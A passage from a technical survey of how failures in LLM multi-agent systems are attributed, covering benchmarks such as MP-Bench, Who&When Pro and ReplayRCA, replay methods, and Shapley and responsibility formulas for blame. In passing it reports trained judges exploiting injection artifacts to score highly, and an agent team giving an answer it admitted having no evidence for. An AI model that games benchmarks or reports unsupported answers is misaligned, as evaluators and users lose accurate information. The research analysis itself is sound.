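Chen and colleagues measured the disagreements, then had the annotators settle them. Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that people can reasonably blame different steps because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. One analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks they could start by writing code.

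Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from CaptainAgent. Three annotators, each with at least five years of experience in AI, worked independently through every log, spending about 115 hours apiece. They marked each step they judged a failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. A step's consensus rate is the share of annotators who marked it as a failure.

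All three annotators marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two marked 27.8%, and a single annotator marked the remaining 56.1%. Pairs of annotators disagreed on up to about 60% of steps, a figure that appears to exclude steps nobody marked. On that basis, the three shares imply that pairs disagreed on an average of about 56% of steps.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement about *causes* than it seems. Under their guide, annotators had to mark every incorrect action, including repeated ones, but did not have to identify the action that decided the outcome. In the late-fee run from the previous section, a thorough annotator would mark the planner's wrong folder name, while a less thorough one would ignore it because the coder recovered. They would count as disagreeing even if both thought the planner's date rule made the run fail. MP-Bench can't distinguish disagreement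 about the cause from differences in thoroughness.

### Whether one-answer scoring makes models look weak

To score a model on MP-Bench, In and colleagues ask it three times for every mistake in a log. They rank the steps by how many of the three answers included them, and compare this with the ranking by human consensus. The measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which comes from research on search engines. If *g*ᵢ is the value of the step that the model ranks in place *i*, then

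DCG = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

and nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the perfect ranking. A step is worth more if more annotators marked it, and it contributes less the further down the model places it.

Suppose three annotators marked the planner's date rule, two marked the reviewer's approval and one marked the wrong folder, and each step's value is the number of marks it received. A model that ranks the approval first and the date rule second, and misses the folder, gets 2 + 3/1.585 = 3.89. The perfect ranking gets 4.76, so the model's nDCG is 0.82. If the date rule were the only label and only the model's top choice counted, the model would score zero.

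On the version of nDCG that considers five steps and gives most weight to consensus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Pooling its answers with those of two OpenAI models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. On a version that covers the full ranking and weights consensus less heavily, OpenAI's o3-mini scored below random on the CaptainAgent logs (0.398 against 0.415), although In and colleagues, who reported these scores, write that every model was well above random.

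The MP-Bench paper concludes from these results that models had looked weak at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The experiment can't show this, because much more than the scoring changed. Compared with the original Who&When tests, the MP-Bench tests used different logs and newer models, queried each model three times, and required models to find every mistake instead of the decisive one. A fair test would score the same answers to the same logs twice, first against one label and then against all the annotators' marks, but the paper doesn't report one.

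There is also evidence against the conclusion. In the tests described in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Terra found 47% of the labelled steps in Who&When with plain prompting and only one answer accepted per run, so one-answer scoring evidently doesn't make a capable model look as if it were guessing. A more modest claim is well supported, which is that when careful readers mark different steps, scoring against a single label will count some defensible answers as wrong, and the highest realistic score on a benchmark is therefore below 100%.

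In and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how well each model's explanations matched the annotators' explanations. The average scores ranged from 6.1 to 8.3 out of 10, and other judge models ranked the systems in almost the same order. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the judge would rate the match between two annotators' explanations.

### Always naming the last step

Disagreement between annotators makes good methods score too low. Scores can also be too high if a method can predict the label from something other than the mistake. The simplest such clue is position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined it in 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

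One of the five is their own SILENT-Bench, in which a single agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Although it does not test multi-agent systems, the labelling problem it exposes could arise in any of them. Its failures are silent, meaning that the agent finishes politely, with no crash or error, but leaves the customer's request undone. Most are omissions, in which the agent gives up and hands the customer to a human.

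When an agent fails by omitting something, no step is obviously the decisive one. For every failed run, Naagarajan and Streif checked by computer whether any change the agent made to the company's database had made the correct result impossible to reach. If so, they labeled the first such change as the decisive step. If not, they by convention labeled the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run.

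As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures in the three sets produced by Llama models. On the 96% set, a method that picked the agent's most unusual hidden state was right 12% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the runs, also did worse than the rule on all three sets. In the 88% set, 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one step, so there is only one possible answer.

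These scores reflect the labelling convention more than skill. Of 596 failures in a larger collection, the database check could confirm the decisive step in only 66. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only confirmed steps, the accuracy of positional guesses fell to nearly chance. On runs by a Qwen model, which more often failed by doing something harmful, always naming the last step was right only 15% of the time. They also told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that for an omission the correct answer was the step where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Many of its earlier answers had been marked wrong because it was following a different convention.

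Outside SILENT-Bench, position is often a much weaker clue. On software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best positional rule was right 5% of the time. TRAIL, a benchmark of long agent traces, has a different problem. Most of its 143 traces (81%) contain more than one annotated error, with an average of four, so choosing one as *the* answer would be another convention.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the best positional guess from every score:

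*L* = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

They call *L* the positional lift. Each rule they compare always names the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. To keep the comparison fair to the method, they choose the best rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other half.

For Who&When, always naming the first step matches 15.9% of the labels in the algorithm-generated runs, and always naming the last step matches 12.1% in the Magentic-One runs. The benchmark's own best result on the Magentic-One runs was 8.6%, so its lift was negative. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results and found that six were clearly above the positional rule after allowing for the small number of runs. The 2026 methods compared in the previous section scored more than twice as high as these rules, so position alone can't explain their results.

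The audit also casts doubt on the 19.1% that Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported for random guessing on the algorithm-generated runs. A random guess in a log of *n* steps is right with probability 1/*n*, and these logs have 5 to 10 steps, so 19.1% would require almost all of them to have only 5. Naagarajan and Streif calculate 12.0%. If that figure is right, GPT-4o's step-by-step score of 15.3% without the correct answer was better than random, though still slightly below the score for always naming the first step.

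### What an injected error leaves behind

Labelling natural failures takes experts many hours. A faster method is to make an agent commit an error at a chosen step of a run and use that step as the label. Researchers can produce thousands of examples this way, and there should be no dispute about where the error is. However, the injection may leave marks unrelated to the error.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the way errors were injected into Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 6,257 text runs, can reveal which step is labelled as the error. Each error was injected by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, after which the run resumed. In ALFAgent, one of the benchmark's eight text systems, the agent normally writes down its reasoning before each action, but the resumed steps contain no reasoning. The last step with reasoning was the labelled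 error in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picks this step is 99.7% accurate without considering what the steps say.

Wording can also identify the faulty step. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that counts the words in each step and never compares steps. It found every error in ALFAgent and 95.2% of those in smolagents, another system in the benchmark, where reasoning continues to the end of the run. In 46 ALFAgent runs, the reasoning at the faulty step begins with "Repetitive loop", words that an agent stuck in a loop would not normally use. Deleting recurring phrases like this barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the ordinary wording of faulty steps differs too. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the classifier detects traces of the injection or mistakes that are obvious from one step. Either way, a method can get a top score without checking a step against the rest of the run,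 although noticing that the late-fee specification contradicts the customer's request requires that check.

Xu and Gao tested whether models use these clues by filling in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text about the task, leaving the error where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 points. Models trained on the benchmark's labels lost far more. Two versions of a small Qwen model fell from almost 100% on the original runs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, to 2.3% and 0.6%. A larger Qwen model fell from 99.7% to between 64% and 69%. The trained models had all learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. On an ordinary failed run, where that clue is absent, they could blame the wrong step without any warning.

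| Test | Method that makes no check across steps | Its score | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, ALFAgent | Names the last step with reasoning | 99.7% | 58.8% |
| AFTraj | Reads the words of one turn at a time | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Aegis, partial credit | Blames every agent | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Aegis, exact set of agents | Blames every agent | 1.5% | 20.7% |

AFTraj's test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures, so the two kinds can be compared. The word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of the 163 right, but both were right on only 36. The classifier did better on injected failures (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). They tied overall only because the test set has about two injected failures for every natural one. Part of the contrast may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures are injected and most of the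 natural ones involve other kinds of task. But in a larger sample from a single domain, the words of a turn were still informative only for injected errors.

Aegis asks which agents in a conversation were at fault, and more than one can be. Xu and Gao found that its main weakness is in the scoring. Its micro-F1 measure combines precision, the share of accused agents that were at fault, with recall, the share of agents at fault that the method accused:

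F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Blaming every agent in the conversation gives low precision (37.8%) but high recall (70.2%), for a score of 49.2%. Recall would have been 100% if the labels were clean, but 417 of the names in them match no agent in the conversation, mostly because of stray capitals or spaces. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, which is not meaningfully better. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 beat blaming everyone by 19 points. The stricter measure is the right one for accountability, because blaming every agent is useless to an investigator and unfair to most of the agents blamed.

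### Which uses of a label-based score survive

These problems have relatively little effect on comparisons that hold the runs and labels fixed. When Chen and colleagues restored the missing inputs, they kept the same judge and labels, and any clue in the agents' outputs was available both with and without those inputs. Their result is good evidence for keeping fuller records, even if some of the labels are debatable.

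Attribution methods can still be ranked, provided they are tested on the same natural failures and clearly beat every rule that ignores the content. Small differences in score mean little. On AFTraj, for example, the top two methods would swap places if the share of injected failures fell from 66% to below 63%. Published scores also need independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce four methods with no public working code, including FAMAS, and couldn't match the reported results for any of them.

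A score can also help a developer decide whether a tool is worth using to narrow a search, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time spent checking it. MP-Bench's consensus ranking suits this use because it puts the steps that most readers would question at the top. Training a judge on injected errors is riskier. Before anyone relies on such a judge, its developers should move or remove the marks that give the injected errors away, as Xu and Gao did, and test the judge on natural failures.

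The scores don't show what percentage of failures a model can trace to their cause in general, because they depend on how many runs are omissions, how many errors are injected, and which rule the annotators followed. The scores are even less suited to settling who was at fault in a particular case. If a high-scoring judge attributes the failure to the late-fee reviewer, the firm still has to find out whether a different review would have prevented the charges and whether checking the customer's request was the reviewer's job. Rerunning the task with a corrected step can help answer only the first question.

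## ReplayRCA, which scores a diagnosis by rerunning the failed task

Anyone who says a step caused a failure also predicts that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently there. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this prediction, which label-based benchmarks do not. A model reads a failed run and proposes one different action at one step. Software then restores the run to that point, makes the change and lets the same agent continue. The diagnosis scores well if the agent succeeds more often than it would have without the change, even if no annotator would have picked that step.

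The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer. A single agent, the worker, uses tools to look up orders and policies, issue refunds, adjust stock and email customers. When the worker declares the task complete, a program scores the run by comparing the shop's records with the correct final state, to the cent, without using a language model.

### Five reruns with the repair and five without

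The protocol runs as follows.

1. The diagnosing model reads the worker's task, instructions and tools, along with the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It answers with a step number *t* and one replacement action *a*′.
2. The software restores the state before step *t*. It repeats every recorded action up to that point and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte.
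3. It carries out *a*′ in place of the worker's own action *a*ₜ, shows the worker the result and lets the worker finish alone. It does this five times, because the worker's later choices vary by chance.
4. It returns to the same state and does the same thing five times with *a*ₜ, the original action. Canale and Soulis call this the paired placebo.
5. It subtracts the second success rate from the first.

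Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair:

ρ(*t*, *a*′) = (1/5) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/5) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

where *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the *j*-th rerun succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In one 44-step run from the benchmark, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The worker issued the refunds, but its email to the customer at step 43 was incomplete. Two of the diagnosing models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each replaced that email with a better one. With either replacement, the worker completed the task in 4 of 5 reruns, compared with 1 of 5 with the original email, so each model scored 80 − 20 = +60 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all 5 reruns, compared with 3 successes in 5 with the original refund, so Gemini scored 0 − 60 = −60 points.

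Subtracting the placebo result removes the successes that the worker would have had without any help, and any effect of the restart itself. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the worker's original action, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. A diagnosis that changed nothing would therefore have scored almost 28 points without the subtraction, but the average with it was −0.6.

A task that succeeded once can also fail by chance when it is rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by real multi-agent frameworks three times each, with the same settings. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, even though they had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

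Earlier work used replay without this control. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to label failed runs for training a small diagnostic model. For each failed run, an analyser model that could see the correct solution proposed a correction to each step in turn. The system reran the task after each correction, and the first step whose correction led to success became the label. The researchers also injected faults into successful runs, and the two methods together produced more than 2,000 labels.

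One lucky rerun is enough to put the label on the wrong step. Suppose a team has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on any rerun, and the mistake that matters is at the sixth step. The procedure reruns the task five times before reaching that step, and the chance that at least one of those reruns succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one does, the procedure labels a harmless step as the mistake. How often this happened in AgenTracer's data depends on how often its teams recovered without help.

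Five reruns of each kind are still too few to settle a single case. If the new email had made no difference and the five successes had fallen at random among the ten reruns, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 21% of the time. This matters less for ReplayRCA, which averages over many failures, than for an investigator with only one to explain.

### Scores on 62 failures

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred. The worker had to fail at least two of three attempts at a task. The researchers then replayed the worker's action five times at the first irreversible step, such as a refund, and dropped the run if more than one replay succeeded. This left 62 failures from 792 first attempts, with an average of 66 steps per failure. One worker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

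The selection makes repairs easier to measure, but it leaves out failures that happened mostly by chance, which may become typical as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three repeatable failures. In each of those, the task succeeded at least 60% of the time when the worker's own action was replayed. Correcting any single step may make little difference to failures like these.

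Thirteen models diagnosed the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish a ranking. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

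For five of the failures, no model's correction led to success, which may be because correcting a single action was not enough. In the 13 runs where the checking program found three or more kinds of error, the average score was only +13.4.

A model's overall score was more stable than its individual diagnoses. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its overall score fell only slightly, from +37.1 to +33.5. But it chose a different step in about a quarter of the runs, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

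Canale and Soulis also tested the last-step guess, which matched most of the labels in some label-based tests. They forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step but let it choose the action, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They conclude that the shortcut doesn't transfer to their benchmark, and they're right that choosing the last step isn't enough to score, because the model still has to find an action that works. But the model kept more than half its score. Some runs fail only because one last action is missing, and when models chose the final step themselves, 90% of the reruns succeeded.

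In a second experiment, models monitored runs in progress and could replace one action before the worker did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was worse at preventing failures this way than at diagnosing finished runs, scoring 14.5 points lower. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

ReplayRCA can test a step only if someone proposes a correction for it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a method that needs no correction. It holds every action before step *k* fixed, has the same model choose the action at step *k* again, and lets the run continue. Many repetitions give a distribution of outcomes, which the method compares with the recorded run. For a run that failed, the effect of step *k* is

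*E*ₖ = 1 − P(failure | do(resample *k*))

If the agent is just as likely to fail after choosing again, the effect is zero. Shah reports each effect with a confidence interval. The method can also force a particular action, change a tool's output, edit the agent's history or swap in another model.

The difficulty is that redrawing one step also redraws every later step. In the five-step late-fee run, the planner first names a folder that doesn't exist and later writes the wrong date rule. Suppose the planner gets the date rule wrong 30% of the time and the coder always follows the specification. These would be the failure rates after redrawing each step, for a reviewer that never checks the customer's request and for one that checks it half the time.

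| Step redrawn | Reviewer never checks the request | Reviewer checks it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0: planner names the folder | 30% | 15% |
| 1: coder finds the invoices | 30% | 15% |
| 2: planner writes the date rule | 30% | 15% |
| 3: coder writes the program | 100% | 50% |
| 4: reviewer approves it | 100% | 50% |

The wrong folder did no harm, but redrawing step 0 helps as much as redrawing step 2 because it gives the planner another try at the date rule. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead chooses the "point of commitment", the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero.

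The rule selects the planner at step 2 when the reviewer never checks the request, and the reviewer at step 4 when the reviewer checks half the time. Who&When's earliest-error rule selects the planner in both cases, so even with replay the diagnosis depends on which convention is used.

Who gets the blame under Shah's rule also depends on how many reruns the investigator can do. If the reviewer checks the request only one time in 50, ten reruns of step 4 will probably all fail, and the planner gets the blame. Several hundred reruns would reveal the small effect at step 4 and shift the blame to the reviewer.

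The validation so far consists of two synthetic cases. In one, the middle step of three decides the outcome, and the method found it. In the other, two steps cause the failure only jointly, and a separate calculation based on Shapley values divided the credit between them almost exactly as it should. Synthetic cases are a sensible start because the true cause is known, but they test only the calculation, since a synthetic run can be restored perfectly. Shah's demonstrations also use mocked tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools that change the outside world.

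### A repair point need not be the cause

Canale and Soulis say that their score doesn't measure root causes. They imagine a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A model could repair the run by making the worker read the policy or issue the right refund, and either answer would count. Likewise, a proper review would probably rescue the late-fee run, although the planner introduced the error. In the late-delivery run, Claude Fable 5.1 scored +60 by having the worker look up an order at step 34. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored +60, by rewriting the email nine steps later.

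A model can repair a run without knowing what the worker got wrong. About half the failures involve images, such as photographed forms, and two of the 13 models scored +42.4 and +39.4 on these failures even though they can't read images. In many of these cases the worker had never opened the image, and telling it to look was enough to repair the run.

A rerun can also succeed with the fault still in place. Luan and colleagues describe a team that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it retrieved didn't contain the figures. On a rerun, the team gave the right answer, 30%, and the benchmark accepted it, but the team said it had relied on general historical patterns and still had no evidence for the answer. ReplayRCA's placebo guards against lucky reruns on average, but its checking program also checks only the final state.

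The best repair also depends on which model continues the run. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose among possible repairs to Qwen2.5-7B's failed runs in a simulated household, testing each candidate with reruns by either the 7B model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B. When the 7B model had to execute the chosen repairs, its probability of success was 0.25 lower with those chosen using the 14B model's reruns than with those chosen using its own. In one run, the best repair was going to the fridge at step 0 for the 7B model and at step 20 for the 14B model.

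Reruns with newer versions of the same model were an even worse basis for choosing repairs. Choosing repairs with reruns by a fine-tuned successor lowered the original agent's success probability by 0.55 to 0.60. ReplayRCA avoids the problem by keeping the same worker throughout. An outside investigator may not be able to do this, because vendors update and retire models. A rerun with the new version would show how that version behaves after the correction, which may do little to explain the old failure.

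### When the earlier state is gone

Restoring a run is easy in OpsWorld because its tools always respond to the same action in the same way. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to restore runs in ordinary multi-agent frameworks. SymTrace records every call to a model or tool and the reply. To replay a run, it restarts the whole team of agents and answers each call with the recorded reply, stopping if a call differs from the recorded one. From the chosen step onward, live models and tools answer the calls instead.

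The test covered 536 failures from three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Restarting from the beginning reproduced the original failure in 68.0% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for SymTrace. SymTrace's advantage was larger when more of the run came from the record, but in most cases only two or three recorded events preceded the chosen step.

A recorded reply restores what the agents saw, but the outside world may no longer match it. If a team created a customer account before the step in question, SymTrace can repeat the message that the account exists, but the account may be missing when the rerun switches to live tools. The late-fee firm could rerun its task fairly easily by having its agents write the program again on an isolated computer. A team that trades shares or negotiates with suppliers could not recreate the original conditions, because prices will have moved and the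 suppliers may answer differently.

Simulators can also fail to reproduce a run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, only 42 runs passed a check that compared printed outputs, database changes and the final verdict with the originals. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless text, such as the expiry time of a login, but four runs had ended with different data in the database even though their outputs and verdicts matched the originals.

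Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Restoring that position too removed every difference.

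The experiment shows that agreement among copies is poor evidence that any of them matches the original. It doesn't show that imperfect restoration leads to wrong diagnoses, because none of these divergences changed the final result and a fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to compare restored runs with an unedited live run and publish how often they agree. They note that Causal Agent Replay names such a measure but gives no figure for it. ReplayRCA partly meets this demand by checking every earlier result against the record, which is easier because the tools in its environment never behave randomly.

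### What a team of agents would need

All of ReplayRCA's scores come from one worker acting alone. The subtraction would work just as well for a team, but a rerun would have to restore each agent's instructions and memory, any memory they share, and the order in which their messages arrived. Every agent that acts after the repair would also have to be the same version that took part in the failure. Results might vary more because more agents make fresh choices after each change, and if they did, five reruns would be even less informative.

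The replacement action is a harder problem. ReplayRCA discards the free text in which an agent states its reasons and shortens the text of emails, so that the diagnosing model can't use a repair to send the worker a plan. But in a team, the faulty action is often itself a message, such as the planner's specification, and correcting it means writing new text for another agent to read. If a diagnosing model replaced the reviewer's approval with "Rejected: count the 30 days from the due date", the coder would probably fix the program, but only because the message contains the answer. The placebo can't remove this advantage, because the original message contained no such help.

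The best result so far on real teams has the same problem. Luan and colleagues used rules and a judge model to flag suspicious steps, then replayed the run up to the flagged step and added an instruction about what seemed to have gone wrong. Intervening once in this way repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures, compared with 6.90% for up to three complete reruns without guidance. Intervening once at a random step repaired 3.73%, and at the last step 1.31%, but these interventions didn't include a description of the symptoms. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from finding the right step and how much from the advice. Giving the same advice at a different step would help to separate the two.

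Teams also fail in ways that no single correction can repair. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a "minimal repair family", the list of all sets of changes that would rescue a run and include no unnecessary change. They tested their method on 24 arithmetic tasks in which a planner passed work to two solvers and a fourth agent combined the results. They corrupted one or both solvers' messages themselves, so they already had the correct versions to put back. Replaying one message at a time missed every failure that required two repairs. Their method also tries pairs, and it recovered the full list in all 24 cases.

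When the specification in the late-fee failure has the wrong date and the coder also gets the arithmetic wrong, the repair family has three entries: a proper review; the right specification with the right arithmetic; and the right date in the code with the right arithmetic. The family describes the failure more fairly than any single label because it includes all three agents. Li and colleagues' search would return only the first entry. To save reruns, it tries a pair of events only if they come from different agents and neither depends on the other. This excludes the second entry, because the coder's work depends on the specification, and the third, because both events are the coder's. Testing every pair would find both entries, but a run of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs, so testing each pair five times would take more than 10,000 reruns for one failure.

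## A shared software bug and three formulas for dividing the blame

A repair family shows which corrections would have prevented a run from failing, but it doesn't measure how much each agent contributed to the failure. Someone dividing a compensation bill needs such a measure, as does a developer who wants to penalise agents in training according to the harm they did. Three well-known formulas provide one, but they can give different results for even the simplest failures.

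In one such failure, the missed bug, a coder writes a program with a bug and sends it to two reviewers. Either reviewer could have stopped the program, but both approve it and it ships. In a second, the double bug, two coders each write half of a program with no reviewers. Each half contains a bug, and either bug alone would crash the program.

### Two failures, three answers

Let *N* be the set of all *n* agents. Let *w*(*E*) equal 1 if the program fails when only the agents in the set *E* make their mistakes, and 0 if it works. In the missed bug, *w*(*N*) = 1 and *w* is 0 for every smaller set, because a correct coder or one careful reviewer would have prevented the failure. In the double bug, *w* is 1 if at least one coder makes a mistake and 0 otherwise.

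The leave-one-out effect compares the actual run with one in which a single agent acts correctly:

*LOO*ᵢ = *w*(*N*) − *w*(*N* − {*i*})

In the missed-bug case, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the coder and for each reviewer. In the double-bug case, it is 1 − 1 = 0 for each coder, because the other coder's bug still crashes the program. ReplayRCA estimates the same kind of effect for a single action.

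The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, considers every order in which the agents could make their mistakes. Everyone starts out acting correctly, and the mistakes then happen one at a time. The agent whose mistake turns success into failure takes all the blame for that order, and its Shapley value is its average over all the orders:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *w*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *w*(*S*) ]

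The sum runs over every set *S* of agents other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of agents in the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those agents come before *i*.

In the missed bug, the program fails only at the third mistake. Each agent comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 = 1/3. In the formula, only the set containing both other agents contributes, with a weight of 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. In the double bug, the first coder to err crashes the program. The empty set contributes (0! × 1! / 2!) × (1 − 0) = 1/2, and the set containing the other coder contributes (1! × 0! / 2!) × (1 − 1) = 0, so each coder gets 1/2.

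*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the third formula, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent. An agent that is not a cause gets 0. In the missed bug, the outcome already depends on each agent, so *k* = 0 and each gets 1. In the double bug, the outcome depends on one coder only after someone corrects the other's bug, so *k* = 1 and each coder gets 1/2.

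| Formula | Missed bug, each of three agents | Double bug, each of two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |

A developer can use leave-one-out to find where a single correction would have worked, but it is a poor measure of blame. In the double bug, two coders crash a program, yet leave-one-out assigns neither of them any blame because correcting one coder's mistake alone would not have prevented the crash.

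The other two formulas agree on the double bug only because the case is simple. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, but each voter's Shapley value is 1/11. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

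The degree of responsibility can miss differences between agents, though. Suppose coder A writes a fatal bug that nobody reviews, while coder B writes one that a reviewer should have caught. Saving the program requires correcting A's mistake and either B's or the reviewer's. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But A's mistake causes the failure in four of the six orders, so A's Shapley value is 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use an example with this structure to point out that the degree of responsibility ignores how many of the possible rescues involve an agent. They also note that it has the advantage of being comparable across cases. A Shapley-type value only ranks an agent against the others in the same case.

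### Which of Shapley's axioms suit blame

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every set of other agents get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** the shares for two failures counted together are the sum of the shares for each.

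A compensation bill requires efficiency, since customers should recover their loss only once. But it is a strange way to measure fault. If a third reviewer also approves the missed bug without reading the code, every agent's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. With 99 careless reviewers, the coder's share is 1%, so a firm could reduce its coder's blame by adding reviewers who read nothing. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, would stay at 1 for everyone.

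Symmetry is reasonable only if *w* captures everything that matters. The coder who wrote the missed bug and the reviewers who overlooked it are interchangeable in *w*, so symmetry requires that they get equal shares, although many people would treat writing a bug differently from overlooking one.

The dummy axiom makes more sense for harm than for conduct. A reviewer who approves a sound program without reading it has caused no failure, but an auditor would still want to know. Additivity is mostly a convenience for adding up blame, though a reviewer who misses the same bug twice may deserve more than twice the blame for missing it once.

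These axioms do not guarantee that duplicates get little credit or blame. In the double bug, each coder's mistake duplicates the effect of the other's, yet Shapley values assign each coder half the blame, while leave-one-out assigns them none. This is a counterexample to a claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Shapley values as a training signal for teams of language models and says that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit.

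### What an agent knew

None of the three formulas considers what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore separate causing an outcome and being responsible for it from being to blame for it. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted:

*blame* = Σₛ Pr(*s*) × *dr*(*s*)

Here *s* ranges over the situations the agent considered possible, Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent gave to each, and *dr*(*s*) is the agent's degree of responsibility in that situation. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

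Suppose the coder in the missed-bug example estimated a 5% chance that its program contained the bug and a 20% chance that each reviewer, independently, would miss it. The coder's degree of blame is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002. A reviewer with the same estimates for the program and the other reviewer has a degree of blame of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. All three agents were fully responsible, but none has a degree of blame above 0.01, because each relied on the others.

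That is an acceptable excuse only if the beliefs were justified. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked. Relative to what the doctor should have believed, the blame is high. Likewise, if the reviewer had access to a failed test, it should have been certain of the bug, and its blame rises to 0.2. If it should also have known that its colleague approves everything, its blame is 1.

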